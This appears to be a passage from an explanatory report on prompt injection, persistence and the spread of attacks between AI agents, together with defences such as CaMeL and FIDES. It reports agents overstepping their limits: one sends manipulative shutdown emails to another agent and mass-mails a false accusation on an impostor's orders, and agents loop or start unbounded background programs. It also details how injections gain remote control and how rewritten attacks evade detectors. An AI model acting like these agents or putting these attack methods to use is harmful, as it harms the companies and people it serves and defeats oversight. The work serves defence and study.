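An attack can skip stages or combine them. Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their list of cases includes 22 attacks that reached four or more stages, with none in 2023, seven in 2024 and 15 from 2025 onwards. Their abstract gives the total as 21 and their introduction as 15, though the 15 may cover only the last period. No attack went beyond five stages. Researchers have demonstrated more elaborate attacks over time, but these counts don't show how common such attacks are, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases and most of them were demonstrations.

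They distinguish two forms of persistence. In the weaker one, the instruction sits in an email, document or calendar entry and takes effect only when the agent looks that item up. If a supplier's email turns up in 2 per cent of the purchasing agent's searches, and the searches are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives a probability of about 87 per cent that it will turn up at least once in 100 searches, without the supplier having to send anything again.

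In the stronger form, the instruction gets into memory that the software adds to every conversation, such as the "memories" ChatGPT keeps about a user, so it comes back no matter what the user asks. Nine of the 36 cases involved the weaker form and six involved the stronger one. Agents like those in the OpenClaw study are vulnerable to the stronger form because they can edit their own instruction files.

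Memory also makes an attack harder to clean up. After the pump manufacturer deletes a supplier's email, a sentence that the agent copied from it can remain in the memory file. Unless the harness recorded its source, the sentence looks like any other note.

### From a stored instruction to remote control

Remote control means that an outsider can keep changing what the agent does. Planting a fixed instruction doesn't allow this. If the instruction asks for last week's orders, it won't help the outsider when they want this week's supplier contracts.

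Brodt and colleagues give two conditions for lasting remote control. The outsider must first achieve persistence, and the application must fetch untrusted data from the internet so that new instructions can reach it. An agent that regularly checks its email can meet the second condition without opening a web page.

Persistence helps even an outsider who can keep sending new emails, because the outsider then has to get past the agent's defences only once. Suppose the outsider needs the agent to take three actions in a row, and each email has a 12 per cent chance of success, as in the invented test of the purchasing agent. Without persistence, each email has to work on its own, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.12³, or about 0.2 per cent. Now suppose the first email instead tries to make the agent save a note to follow this sender's instructions, and an agent with that note obeys each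 later message 90 per cent of the time. The chance that the note and all three actions succeed is 0.12 × 0.9³, or almost 9 per cent.

Only two of the 36 cases achieved remote control through the model's instructions alone. In ZombAI, a demonstration from October 2024, a web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory to return repeatedly to a page on the programming site GitHub and do what it found there. The attacker could then give ChatGPT new orders by editing that page. In January 2026, researchers demonstrated Reprompt, which made Microsoft Copilot keep fetching new instructions from a server they controlled. Reprompt lasted only one session, so it barely fits Brodt and colleagues' definition of persistence.

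EchoLeak is not among the two. It could extract data repeatedly, but the email's instructions stayed the same.

The low number is only partly reassuring. In several other cases, the attacker used an injection to make an agent run code and then installed ordinary malware, which provided remote control without any further need for the model. Other attackers wanted only a single theft or transfer, for which one instruction was enough.

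### The rulebook that an outsider could edit

Shapira and colleagues gained remote control of Ash, one of the agents in the OpenClaw study, without hiding any text. A researcher who was not Ash's owner suggested to Ash that they write a constitution, or set of rules, for how Ash should manage its Discord server. They put the document on GitHub, where the researcher could still edit it, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file.

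The researcher then added "holidays", each with its own rules of behaviour. On one, Ash had to try to get other agents to shut down. On another, it could send professional emails on request without asking for permission. A third only required it to speak in different styles, such as a film trailer's. When the researcher asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash followed the holiday's rules and sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux, to try to get it to shut down.

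The researcher also added a table of banned members, with invented reasons such as violence or breaches of privacy, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed the listed people, including some of the researchers, from the server.

When Ash saved the link to the document in its memory, it gave the researcher a standing command channel. Until then, the researcher had to persuade Ash each time. Afterwards, anyone who could edit the document could change the rules Ash followed. If Ash had copied the text into its memory instead, the researcher would still have had lasting influence, but only through the rules Ash had already seen, and the owner could have read those rules in the memory file. With a link, the rules in the document changed while the memory file stayed the same, so an owner who had checked the link on the first day would have had no reason to check it again.

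The researcher had to remind Ash to consult the document, so the control was not fully automatic. But a line in the checklist that OpenClaw agents go through every half hour could have served as the reminder. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash failed because it could not ask why it was following these rules or recognise that someone with no authority was changing them.

The purchasing agent could create the same problem with the shared price sheet, which suppliers' sales staff can edit. If the agent saves a note saying that the delivery rules are in the sheet, the sales staff can give it orders, even though the company never made the sheet a command channel and nobody has changed any permissions. A test before the agent saved the note might have found that the sheet affected only price comparisons. The same test afterwards could find that it affected almost anything the agent does,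 so the company would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's memory changes.

### Attacks split over many conversations

An outsider who can contact an agent repeatedly can also divide an attack into harmless-looking pieces. A company that checks each conversation separately might not notice the attack. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports that this happened in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Over many sessions, the attackers convinced an AI agent that it was doing authorised security testing, and it carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion. The attackers were using the agent themselves rather than steering someone else's, but they split up the attack in the same way.

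Azarafrooz built a benchmark to measure how well detectors recognise such attacks, not whether agents would carry them out. In one scenario, which takes place over six conversations, someone asks an agent what data it can reach, has it read and summarise a configuration file, and finally has it send the encoded summary to an outside address. The benchmark contains 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which are designed to resemble attacks. An attack consists of about four messages on average, spread among 22 to 40 conversations.

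Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first read each conversation separately, and the second read the complete log at once. The third read only a memory of up to 50 messages, which a separate program chose because they stood out from the rest.

In a second version of the benchmark, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the conversations the first detector had flagged, trying to make them look harmless. It had to keep the file names, web addresses and tools that connected the conversations. It got 90 of the 113 flagged conversations past the detector.

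| What the detector read | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, rewritten (of 26) | False alarms (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| The complete log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| A memory of up to 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The detector that read one conversation at a time caught all of the original attacks even though they were split up, but it also raised an alarm in 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. It missed attacks only after the other model had rewritten them to look like authorised work.

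Although the second detector had the complete log, which contained all the pieces, it found only five of the 12 rewritten attacks in which no single conversation looked suspicious any more. (The paper's text gives 14 such attacks, but its tables give 12.) It also missed six attacks that the first detector still caught. The log never filled more than 15 per cent of the model's context window. Azarafrooz concludes that the few suspicious messages got lost among the ordinary ones, and that a larger context window would not solve the problem.

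The third detector did best on the rewritten attacks, catching 19 of 26, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The detector that read the complete log caught 13. With so few attacks, these results are consistent with true catch rates of 54 to 86 per cent for the third detector and 32 to 68 per cent for the other. The scenarios are artificial, all the models come from one company, and Azarafrooz, who works at Intrinsec AI, proposed the winning method. The instructions for the detectors were first drafts, so better ones might change the ranking.

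The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether a warning would come in time. The detector with the complete log produced its result only after the last conversation, and the third detector's results show whether it recognised an attack, but not whether it did so before the damage. If a supplier's emails got the purchasing agent to change a bank account on Tuesday and the finance department paid on Friday, detecting the attack on Saturday would be too late to stop the payment.

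## Spread to other agents and other organisations

The fraudulent account number caused harm within one company, through a record that the finance department relied on. But the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent also writes to suppliers' agents, and its messages become part of their input. An instruction that one agent fails to reject can therefore spread to agents that the outsider could not have contacted directly, including some at other companies.

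### How a request gains authority on the way

When one agent sends a message to another, the second agent's harness puts it into the context window much as it would a message from a person. The second model receives the message without the material the first agent had read. According to Reid and colleagues, it also tends to treat the request as if somebody has approved it, because developers don't generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

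A claim can gain credibility in this way even when no outsider is involved. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and file storage. Four of the agents were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. It asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet to look up the list, which led that agent to create an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list was real. They spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

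An outsider's request can become more convincing in the same way. Suppose a thief posing as a freight company emails the purchasing agent and asks for all deliveries to go to a depot across town, because roadworks have closed the road to the factory.

| Handover | What the next agent reads | Who seems to be asking | What the next agent can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief to purchasing agent | A request to send deliveries to a depot because of roadworks | A freight company | The address the mail came from |
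| Purchasing agent to the supplier's sales agent | A new delivery address for all open orders | The customer | That the message came from the customer's agent |
| Sales agent to the supplier's warehouse agent | A changed address in the order record | The supplier's own sales department | That the sales agent may edit orders |

At the second handover, the purchasing agent doesn't mention the roadworks or the freight company. It has no reason to, since a customer may choose where its goods go. The sales agent confirms that the message came from the customer's agent, but it has no way to check where that agent got the address. The thief has used the purchasing agent to exploit the company's standing as a customer, and a lorry takes the bearings to the depot. In the original confused deputy case, a user similarly got Tymshare's compiler to write a file using the compiler's own permission.

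Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. A form for address changes could include a field for the source of the request, and the sales agent could refuse any form that left it blank. This would help if somebody at the supplier then telephoned the factory, but much less if the purchasing agent filled in the freight company's name and the sales agent accepted that as an ordinary reason.

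### A support ticket that enlisted a second agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that a person with permission to do little more than write tickets could exploit the agents' ability to pass tasks to one another.

Costello set up an ordinary user who could create tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he put instructions for AI agents in the description of a ticket. An administrator then used an agent that reads and summarises tickets. That agent followed the instructions and enlisted a second agent, which can also create and change records. The agents copied the text of another ticket, which the user was not allowed to open, into the user's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on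 throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email the contents of records to outsiders.

None of this required an agent to exceed its permissions. By default, Now Assist agents work with the rights of the person who started the task. Here the administrator had started it and was allowed to read both tickets. The author of the instructions had far fewer rights, but the software did not take this into account.

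Three default settings made the cooperation possible. The standard models supported it, agents that a company published to the same chat channel automatically formed a team, and each published agent was visible to the rest of its team. A background component then chose the most suitable agent for each task. AppOmni points out that most users, and even administrators, don't know this component exists.

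ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended. According to The Hacker News (2025), the company then updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly. Costello also called the behaviour expected rather than a bug. ServiceNow's reply is partly fair, because customers can put agents into separate teams and require a person to approve each change to a record. But customers who never looked at the settings got the risky ones by default, and had little reason to suspect that a ticket-sorting agent could lead to changes in other records.

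AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding, because in November 2025 it announced a product to protect ServiceNow's agents against such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). However, ServiceNow did not dispute that the test worked. Costello describes tests rather than an attack on a customer and gives no success rate, so the case shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

### Nine days of conversation

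Two agents can also keep replying to each other. Shapira and colleagues became interested in this after two of their OpenClaw agents seemed to be answering each other without end. The agents' owner took one of them, Flux, offline in alarm, but a person had in fact been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop.

The first three attempts did not produce a lasting conversation. When a non-owner asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, Ash stopped after about three minutes. When the non-owner asked it to write the time of each check into the file it was checking, Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but did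 not step in, and Flux recovered by itself after about six minutes.

In the fourth attempt, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and another question. They kept this up for at least nine days. The first question was about how agents coordinate, and the two went on to design a coordination protocol. Flux also scheduled a recurring check for new messages from Ash, again with no end date.

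The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually charge, when the researchers wrote up the case. That is about the length of a short novel, so the conversation was cheap. The task had no stopping point for either agent, so one request from a stranger occupied both for more than a week, which is more worrying than the cost. The purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent could get into a similar exchange if each had instructions to always answer the other's last offer, and their messages might include orders.

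### An accusation sent to everyone

After the two-week study ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, using the private-channel method that had worked before. She told Ash that a man called Haman Harasha was trying to harm its owner and all Jews. She asked it to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about him on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Ash emailed the warning to its whole mailing list and to others outside it. Within minutes, study participants were asking the researcher about it.

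The name belongs to the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so the message defamed no real person. If it had, the damage would have been hard to undo, even with a retraction sent to the same mailboxes. Many of the recipients knew Ash, so they had more reason to take the accusation seriously than if a stranger had sent it.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether agents share judgements about people with other agents, but the result was inconclusive. Moltbook had temporarily suspended Ash's account for unrelated reasons, so the post never appeared, and the reported responses came from people. Doug's earlier warning to Mira is better evidence of such sharing.

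### Prompts that copy themselves

A message spreads by itself if it makes each agent that reads it pass it on. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in a laboratory with Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They sent an AI email assistant a message containing text that made it copy the same text into its own emails, where the next assistant would read it. Reid and colleagues report that Lee and Tiwari described a version that spreads between cooperating agents in the same year and called it "prompt infection".

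Whether such a text dies out or takes off depends on two quantities. Let n be the number of other agents that an affected agent writes to, and p the probability that a recipient both obeys the text and passes it on. Each affected agent then affects on average

R = n × p

others, and the expected number of newly affected agents after g rounds is Rᵍ. If R is below 1, the spread eventually stops, having reached 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including the first. If R is above 1, it can keep growing until there are few unaffected agents left to reach.

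Suppose every agent writes to 20 others. If p is 4 per cent, R is 0.8 and an outbreak reaches five agents on average. If p is 6 per cent, R is 1.2 and the tenth round adds about six agents on average, with more in every round after that. A modest improvement in the models can therefore stop an outbreak, but having each agent write to twice as many others can cancel the improvement. The formula treats agents as independent, although many run on the same model.

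The OpenClaw study provides some evidence about newer agents. One agent refused to pass on a false system announcement that was meant to work like a worm. Agents that read it were supposed to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false report that the platform was about to wipe its data.

Ash, however, gave another agent, Jarvis, the link to the rulebook that a researcher could edit from outside, and explained what the document was for. No person had asked it to do either. Shapira and colleagues see this as extending the researcher's control to a second agent, but they do not report that Jarvis followed the rules. Unlike the announcement, a set of community rules does not look like an attack, so agents will probably share it.

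A text can also reach many agents without any of them passing it on, if they all use the same tool and its description enters their context windows. Reid and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which hostile tool descriptions were highly effective against agents. In a 2026 study by Qu and colleagues, instructions hidden in the documentation of "skills", which are add-ons that teach an agent a task, got past the defences of four major agent frameworks. Agents now write many of these tools. Britain's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6 per cent of servers for one common tool standard in early 2025 and in 62 per cent a year later.

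### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues, and its posts are read by other people's agents. A risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam, which Reid and colleagues summarise, counted 506 injection attempts on the platform within 72 hours. One participant had posted the same text 60 times. Some posts told any AI agent reading them to vote for a particular post or follow a particular account, and others contained commands meant to use the agent's own login details. These figures do not show how many agents obeyed.

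It is much harder to tell what agents on Moltbook did of their own accord. Ash published an account of its first week there, and Shapira and colleagues describe that post as Ash's own doing. Ash also published a post on the lessons of resetting its mail setup to protect a secret, but only after its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. The accusation against Haman Harasha would have been a third post, ordered by an impostor. All three would have appeared under Ash's name, so a reader could not have told who was behind each.

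Another agent responded to the mail incident by putting Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. It might have judged Ash on the basis of a post, which would be an example of agents influencing each other. But that agent's owner might equally have told it to keep such a list, and the post no longer exists.

For a time, Moltbook also allowed people to change any existing post without logging in, according to Reid and colleagues. Even a post that an agent wrote alone might therefore contain someone else's words by the time another agent read it. An owner who checked a post before letting an agent use it could not be sure that it had stayed the same. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence about how agents behave when nobody is directing them, though it is good evidence that outsiders plant instructions where agents will read them.

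### Three tiers of governance

The pump manufacturer can rewrite its own agent's instructions, but not those of a supplier's sales agent or an unknown agent on a social network. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers by the rules their participants share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, either by agreement among themselves or on the terms of a marketplace. In an open environment, no authority governs all the participants.

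| Tier | What the company can do alone | What needs other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Fix the format of messages between agents, reduce permissions at each handover, log the whole chain, test all the agents together, shut down an agent along with any it has started | Very little, apart from what its software suppliers control |
| Federated governance | Limit its own agent's tools and contacts, filter incoming and outgoing text, have people approve large commitments, test against imitations of its partners' agents | Joining up logs, agreeing on what terms mean, testing the real agents together, setting cancellation periods |
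| Open environment | Keep the agent's task and tools narrow, cap how much it can do or spend, distrust every counterpart and tool result, or stay away | Finding out who is behind an unknown agent, stopping it, withdrawing a compromised public tool |

Between the first tier and the second, the company loses control over some of the agents and access to part of the record, as the stolen bearings show. If the purchasing, sales and warehouse agents all belonged to the pump manufacturer, it could require the warehouse agent to check every new address with the factory, and it could trace the theft through its own log from the lorry back to the thief's email. With two companies, the manufacturer's log shows an email and an outgoing message, while the supplier's log shows an instruction from a customer. Both logs are accurate, but an investigator needs both and a way to match their entries. A shared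 log with signed entries would help, though Reid and colleagues note that a signature shows only that a participant vouched for the record, not that the action took place.

A company that has all the controls available may still not use them. Costello tested ServiceNow's agents at the first tier, where the company using the software could have separated them or required approvals without asking anyone else.

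In an open environment, a company has to choose between severely limiting what its agent can do and relying on public services that identify agents or record their reputation. Reid and colleagues consider these services largely immature, and dishonest agents could manipulate them by registering many times or praising each other. Limiting the agent makes it less useful. An agent that only gives suppliers standard answers about delivery slots is fairly safe even if every sender is hostile, but a buyer still has to negotiate the prices.

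This framework goes beyond current practice. Reid and colleagues spoke to companies in several industries and found in mid-2026 that few deliberately connected agents from different parts of their business. Agents that dealt with the public usually had narrow tasks and strict limits. Some dangers that the report assigns to open environments, such as agents taking over the services meant to check them, have not yet appeared on a large scale.

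### When a system changes tier unnoticed

A company can move to another tier without installing anything. Suppose an order clerk at a valve supplier connects an AI assistant to her mailbox and lets it answer routine messages. Her address and signature stay the same. The pump manufacturer hasn't changed its purchasing agent's permissions or instructions, and nobody there knows that their agent is now dealing with another agent.

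Reid and colleagues define a system's tier by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. One such clerk, or one customer with an AI browser, is therefore enough to move a system out of singular governance. If the supply contract sets rules for agents, and the company can rely on the supplier to keep them, the system becomes federated. If the contract has no such rules, the system is in effect an open environment, even though the two firms have known each other for years.

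This is hard to reconcile with the same report's statement that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. The pump manufacturer chose only to exchange mail with a person. It could ask suppliers to declare their agents, but it could not easily verify the answers, and the clerk might not think of her assistant as an agent. It is safer to assume that software may be reading and answering mail at any outside address.

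The change matters because people had been providing unwritten checks. The clerk might have wondered why a factory suddenly wanted its valves delivered to a depot, and phoned to ask. She would also have grown tired after the third revised offer, whereas her assistant can reply at any hour, as often as the purchasing agent writes. Any test of the purchasing agent that relied on a person replying is now out of date.

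An agent can also leave its tier by opening a new channel itself. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from a Telegram bot that the attackers controlled. A company could therefore have a contract with every partner it knows about and still have an agent that takes messages from a stranger. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend letting an agent connect only to services on an approved list, which the company can enforce without anyone else's cooperation.

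## Limiting what each channel can make the agent do

A list of approved services works even if a hostile message has completely deceived the model, because ordinary software checks the list before making a connection. Training and detectors only make deception less likely. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a defence that works 99 per cent of the time is a failure in security, because attackers look for the other 1 per cent.

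The pump manufacturer can put similar checks in front of every tool its purchasing agent uses. To do this, it needs a reliable record of who asked for an action and whose text influenced it, and rules about what those people may make the agent do.

### Checking who is asking

An impostor took over the agent Ash because the model judged identity by a display name. The harness can instead look up the sender's permanent account ID in a staff list and pass the ID directly to the order tool, which applies that person's spending limit. The model never handles the ID, so a persuasive message can't change it.

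Knowing who someone is doesn't determine what they may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called SAGA that separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request. With such a system, a supplier could write to the purchasing agent about an invoice without gaining permission to change any records.

Separate sessions also help. If the harness gives each person their own context window and keeps the agent's memory and stored transcripts separate too, a supplier can't extract what a buyer said in another conversation. Yang and colleagues gave each simulated user a private session, but the model still saw everyone's messages together when it decided what to do, so it had to rely on its own judgement to keep people's secrets.

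A drawback of separate sessions is that an instruction meant for all of them reaches only one. If the purchasing manager tells the agent in her session not to place orders above €5,000, it won't see that instruction when it talks to a buyer in another session. The company can solve this by having her set the limit in the order tool, so that it applies in every session.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a check for agents that use private records while talking to several people. Someone first registers each record's owner and the people who may receive it. Software then tracks which records could have influenced the agent's output and checks whether the recipient may have them. Because the check doesn't rely on the output's wording, it can also catch a paraphrase. A check like this could have stopped Jarvis from handing over the emails that contained its owner's social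 security number, however the non-owner phrased the request.

### Lending the agent the requester's rights

The purchasing agent remains a confused deputy as long as it uses its own broad permissions for everyone. Delegated credentials avoid this. When a buyer asks for an order, the harness obtains a token, which the order system accepts as proof of permission. The token carries the buyer's rights instead of the agent's, and the company can narrow those rights further, for example to one order from an approved supplier today. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that use cryptography to let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. If the purchasing agent passes the task to another agent, that agent can't use the token to gain extra rights.

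A token can still leave out part of what the company decided. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, but the credential records only that the agent may send mail. The mail service would therefore also deliver the summary to Bob, even though it checks the credential correctly. To find this gap, a company has to try the forbidden action with the agent's credentials and see whether the tool accepts it, because watching an agent that behaves well won't reveal the problem.

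Several tokens can also together allow more than the company intended. If a buyer needs one pump motor and two agents each receive permission to buy one, the company can end up with two motors even though both agents stayed within their limits. The order system therefore needs a shared limit and must check and reserve the remaining quantity in one indivisible step.

Delegated credentials would not have prevented the ServiceNow attack, because the agents there already worked with the rights of the administrator who started the task. Authentication doesn't help either when a buyer forwards a hostile email, since the buyer's account, session and token are all genuine.

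### Rules on combinations of abilities

Giving an agent fewer abilities at once limits what hostile text can make it do. In June 2025, Willison called his three conditions for data theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For instance, if the purchasing agent couldn't read contracts, no supplier could use it to steal them.

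But the trifecta is only about stolen data. An outsider who gets the agent to change a bank account doesn't need to see anything confidential, so an agent without access to private data could still send the company's money to the wrong place.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discussed in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), also covers harmful actions. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

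Every permitted pair still allows some harm. An agent that can read and answer strangers' mail, but has no access to anything sensitive, could make false promises in the company's name. If an agent can read mail and contracts but can't act, a hostile email could falsify the summary a buyer relies on. An agent that receives no untrusted input can still misunderstand a legitimate instruction. Memory also weakens the rule, because a note saved in a session with untrusted input may be loaded into a later session that supposedly has none.

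The purchasing agent has all three properties, so under Meta's rule it would need supervision. The company could also make the agent less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Labels that stay with the data

Combination rules treat a session as a whole. Information-flow control is more precise, because it follows each piece of data and limits what that data can affect. The computer scientist Kenneth Biba proposed an early form of it in 1977. He gave every program and file an integrity level i, which is higher the more an organisation can rely on it. In one version of his rule, a program that reads a less reliable file drops to that file's level:

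i(program after reading) = min(i(program before reading), i(file)).

The program can then write only to files at or below its new level, so it can't pass unreliable material into a reliable file.

Suppose the pump manufacturer uses level 0 for text from outsiders, level 1 for staff requests and orders, and level 2 for bank details that finance has verified. The agent starts a buyer's task at level 1, where it can place orders but can't change a verified bank account. When it opens a supplier's email, it drops to level 0 and can no longer place orders, even if the email has deceived the model. But it also drops to level 0 if the email only confirms a delivery date.

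Provenance labels allow finer distinctions. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a group at Microsoft describes labels that record who may read a piece of data and who might have written it. When software combines data x and y, it calculates the new label as follows:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

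For example, if two suppliers may each read only their own quote, neither may read a comparison of the two quotes. If a buyer forwards a supplier's email, both the buyer and the supplier belong on the list of possible writers, but the software can add the supplier only if it recognises the forwarded part.

Nobody can say exactly which sentences influenced a language model's output, so Costa and colleagues give the output the combined labels of everything the model read. Software then applies two rules before each tool call. The agent may take an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced the action, and it may send information out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

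If the model reads one hostile email, the strict version of these rules blocks nearly everything it tries to do afterwards. Two newer systems, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, avoid much of this blocking by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

### CaMeL

CaMeL develops an idea from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never sees that text and refers to it by a name, such as "email 1".

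Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing agent to order twenty sets of bearings from whichever of two approved suppliers quotes the lower price. CaMeL would handle this in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the buyer's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program to fetch both quotes, compare the prices and place the order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the suppliers' emails in variables.
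3. The quarantined model extracts a price from each email.
4. The interpreter records that these prices came from the suppliers' emails.
5. Before it calls the order tool, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which might let a supplier's email provide the price but not the delivery address.

A hostile instruction in one of the emails can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before any model read the emails.

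The interpreter's records correct a weakness in Willison's original proposal. His design kept hostile text from choosing the tools, but not from changing the data they received. In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. CaMeL tracks where the address came from, so it can ask the user before sending anything to an unknown recipient.

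CaMeL's developers claimed that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers most often use for such defences. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks involve simulated office software, travel bookings, a bank and the workplace chat service Slack. The security tests hide attacks in data that the agent's tools return.

### FIDES

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop instead of writing a complete program in advance. It puts a tool's result into a variable only if showing the result to the planning model would make that model's context less trusted or more confidential. The planning model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading it, have an isolated model answer a question about it, or read it and accept tighter restrictions on its own later actions.

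Limiting a question to a fixed set of answers leaves little room for a hostile instruction. For example, the planning model needs only a yes or no to find out whether an email asks for a meeting. But an answer in a safe format can still cause harm. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a source answers "yes" when asked whether a confidential draft may leave the organisation. Someone still has to decide whether that source has the authority to approve the release.

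Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent, with and without policy checks. It shows the number of successful attacks, by the researchers' own count, and the percentage of tasks each version completed when not under attack.

| Version | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
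| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks alone stopped every attack, and the variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the checks. Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected ordinary agent completed 84 per cent of tasks, the protected one 42 per cent and FIDES 50 per cent. FIDES did worse than the protected ordinary agent only on travel. The policies allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks did not reduce the number of travel tasks the ordinary agent completed, but GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks, and its average lead over the protected ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

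The count of zero successful attacks depends on which cases Costa and colleagues discounted. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks on FIDES still succeeded. The researchers discounted these and similar cases because a check had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text. A company might still care about altered text if it contains a price.

The researchers also marked a field as untrusted only if one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. In one banking task, the agent has to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transactions by their amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, and changed the password without reading the descriptions. But someone who sends money chooses the amount, so in a real bank an outsider might have been able to trigger the change.

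Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as using ordinary software to check each tool call, which contradicts the criticism in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the language model. The standard version of FIDES does have a related gap, because it treats answers to the user as harmless and doesn't check them. That makes sense if the user is the agent's owner, but not if the person asking is a supplier.

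### Results with newer models and attacks

AgentDojo's fixed attacks have become too easy for some recent models to resist. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected original attacks worked on a recent model, even without a defence. Attacks in new test cases succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time against the undefended model and 2.5 per cent against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5 per cent of the tasks. PromptArmor, another defence, let through 7.5 per cent of the attacks and completed 90 per cent of the tasks. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 40 cases, in which 2.5 per cent would be a single attack, so the difference in security between the two defences is less certain than the difference in usefulness.

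*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a language model revises after each attempt. A detector called PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Progent, which checks every tool call against a policy, resisted the revised attacks much better. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user let the material the agent was reading determine what it should do. Telling a purchasing agent to "deal with the supplier's email" is therefore riskier than asking it to find the delivery date.

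Protecting each agent separately isn't always enough either. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents, each running CaMeL, had to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. A database contained a hostile instruction, which the first two agents handled only as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the request as a trusted instruction. The third agent sent the applicants' details to both the colleague and the attacker.

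Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the data's labels. They compared it with ordinary CaMeL on five models, using 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so its results don't measure how much CaMeL helps.

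On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies on where data may go, so these results only cover its protection against changes to the plan.

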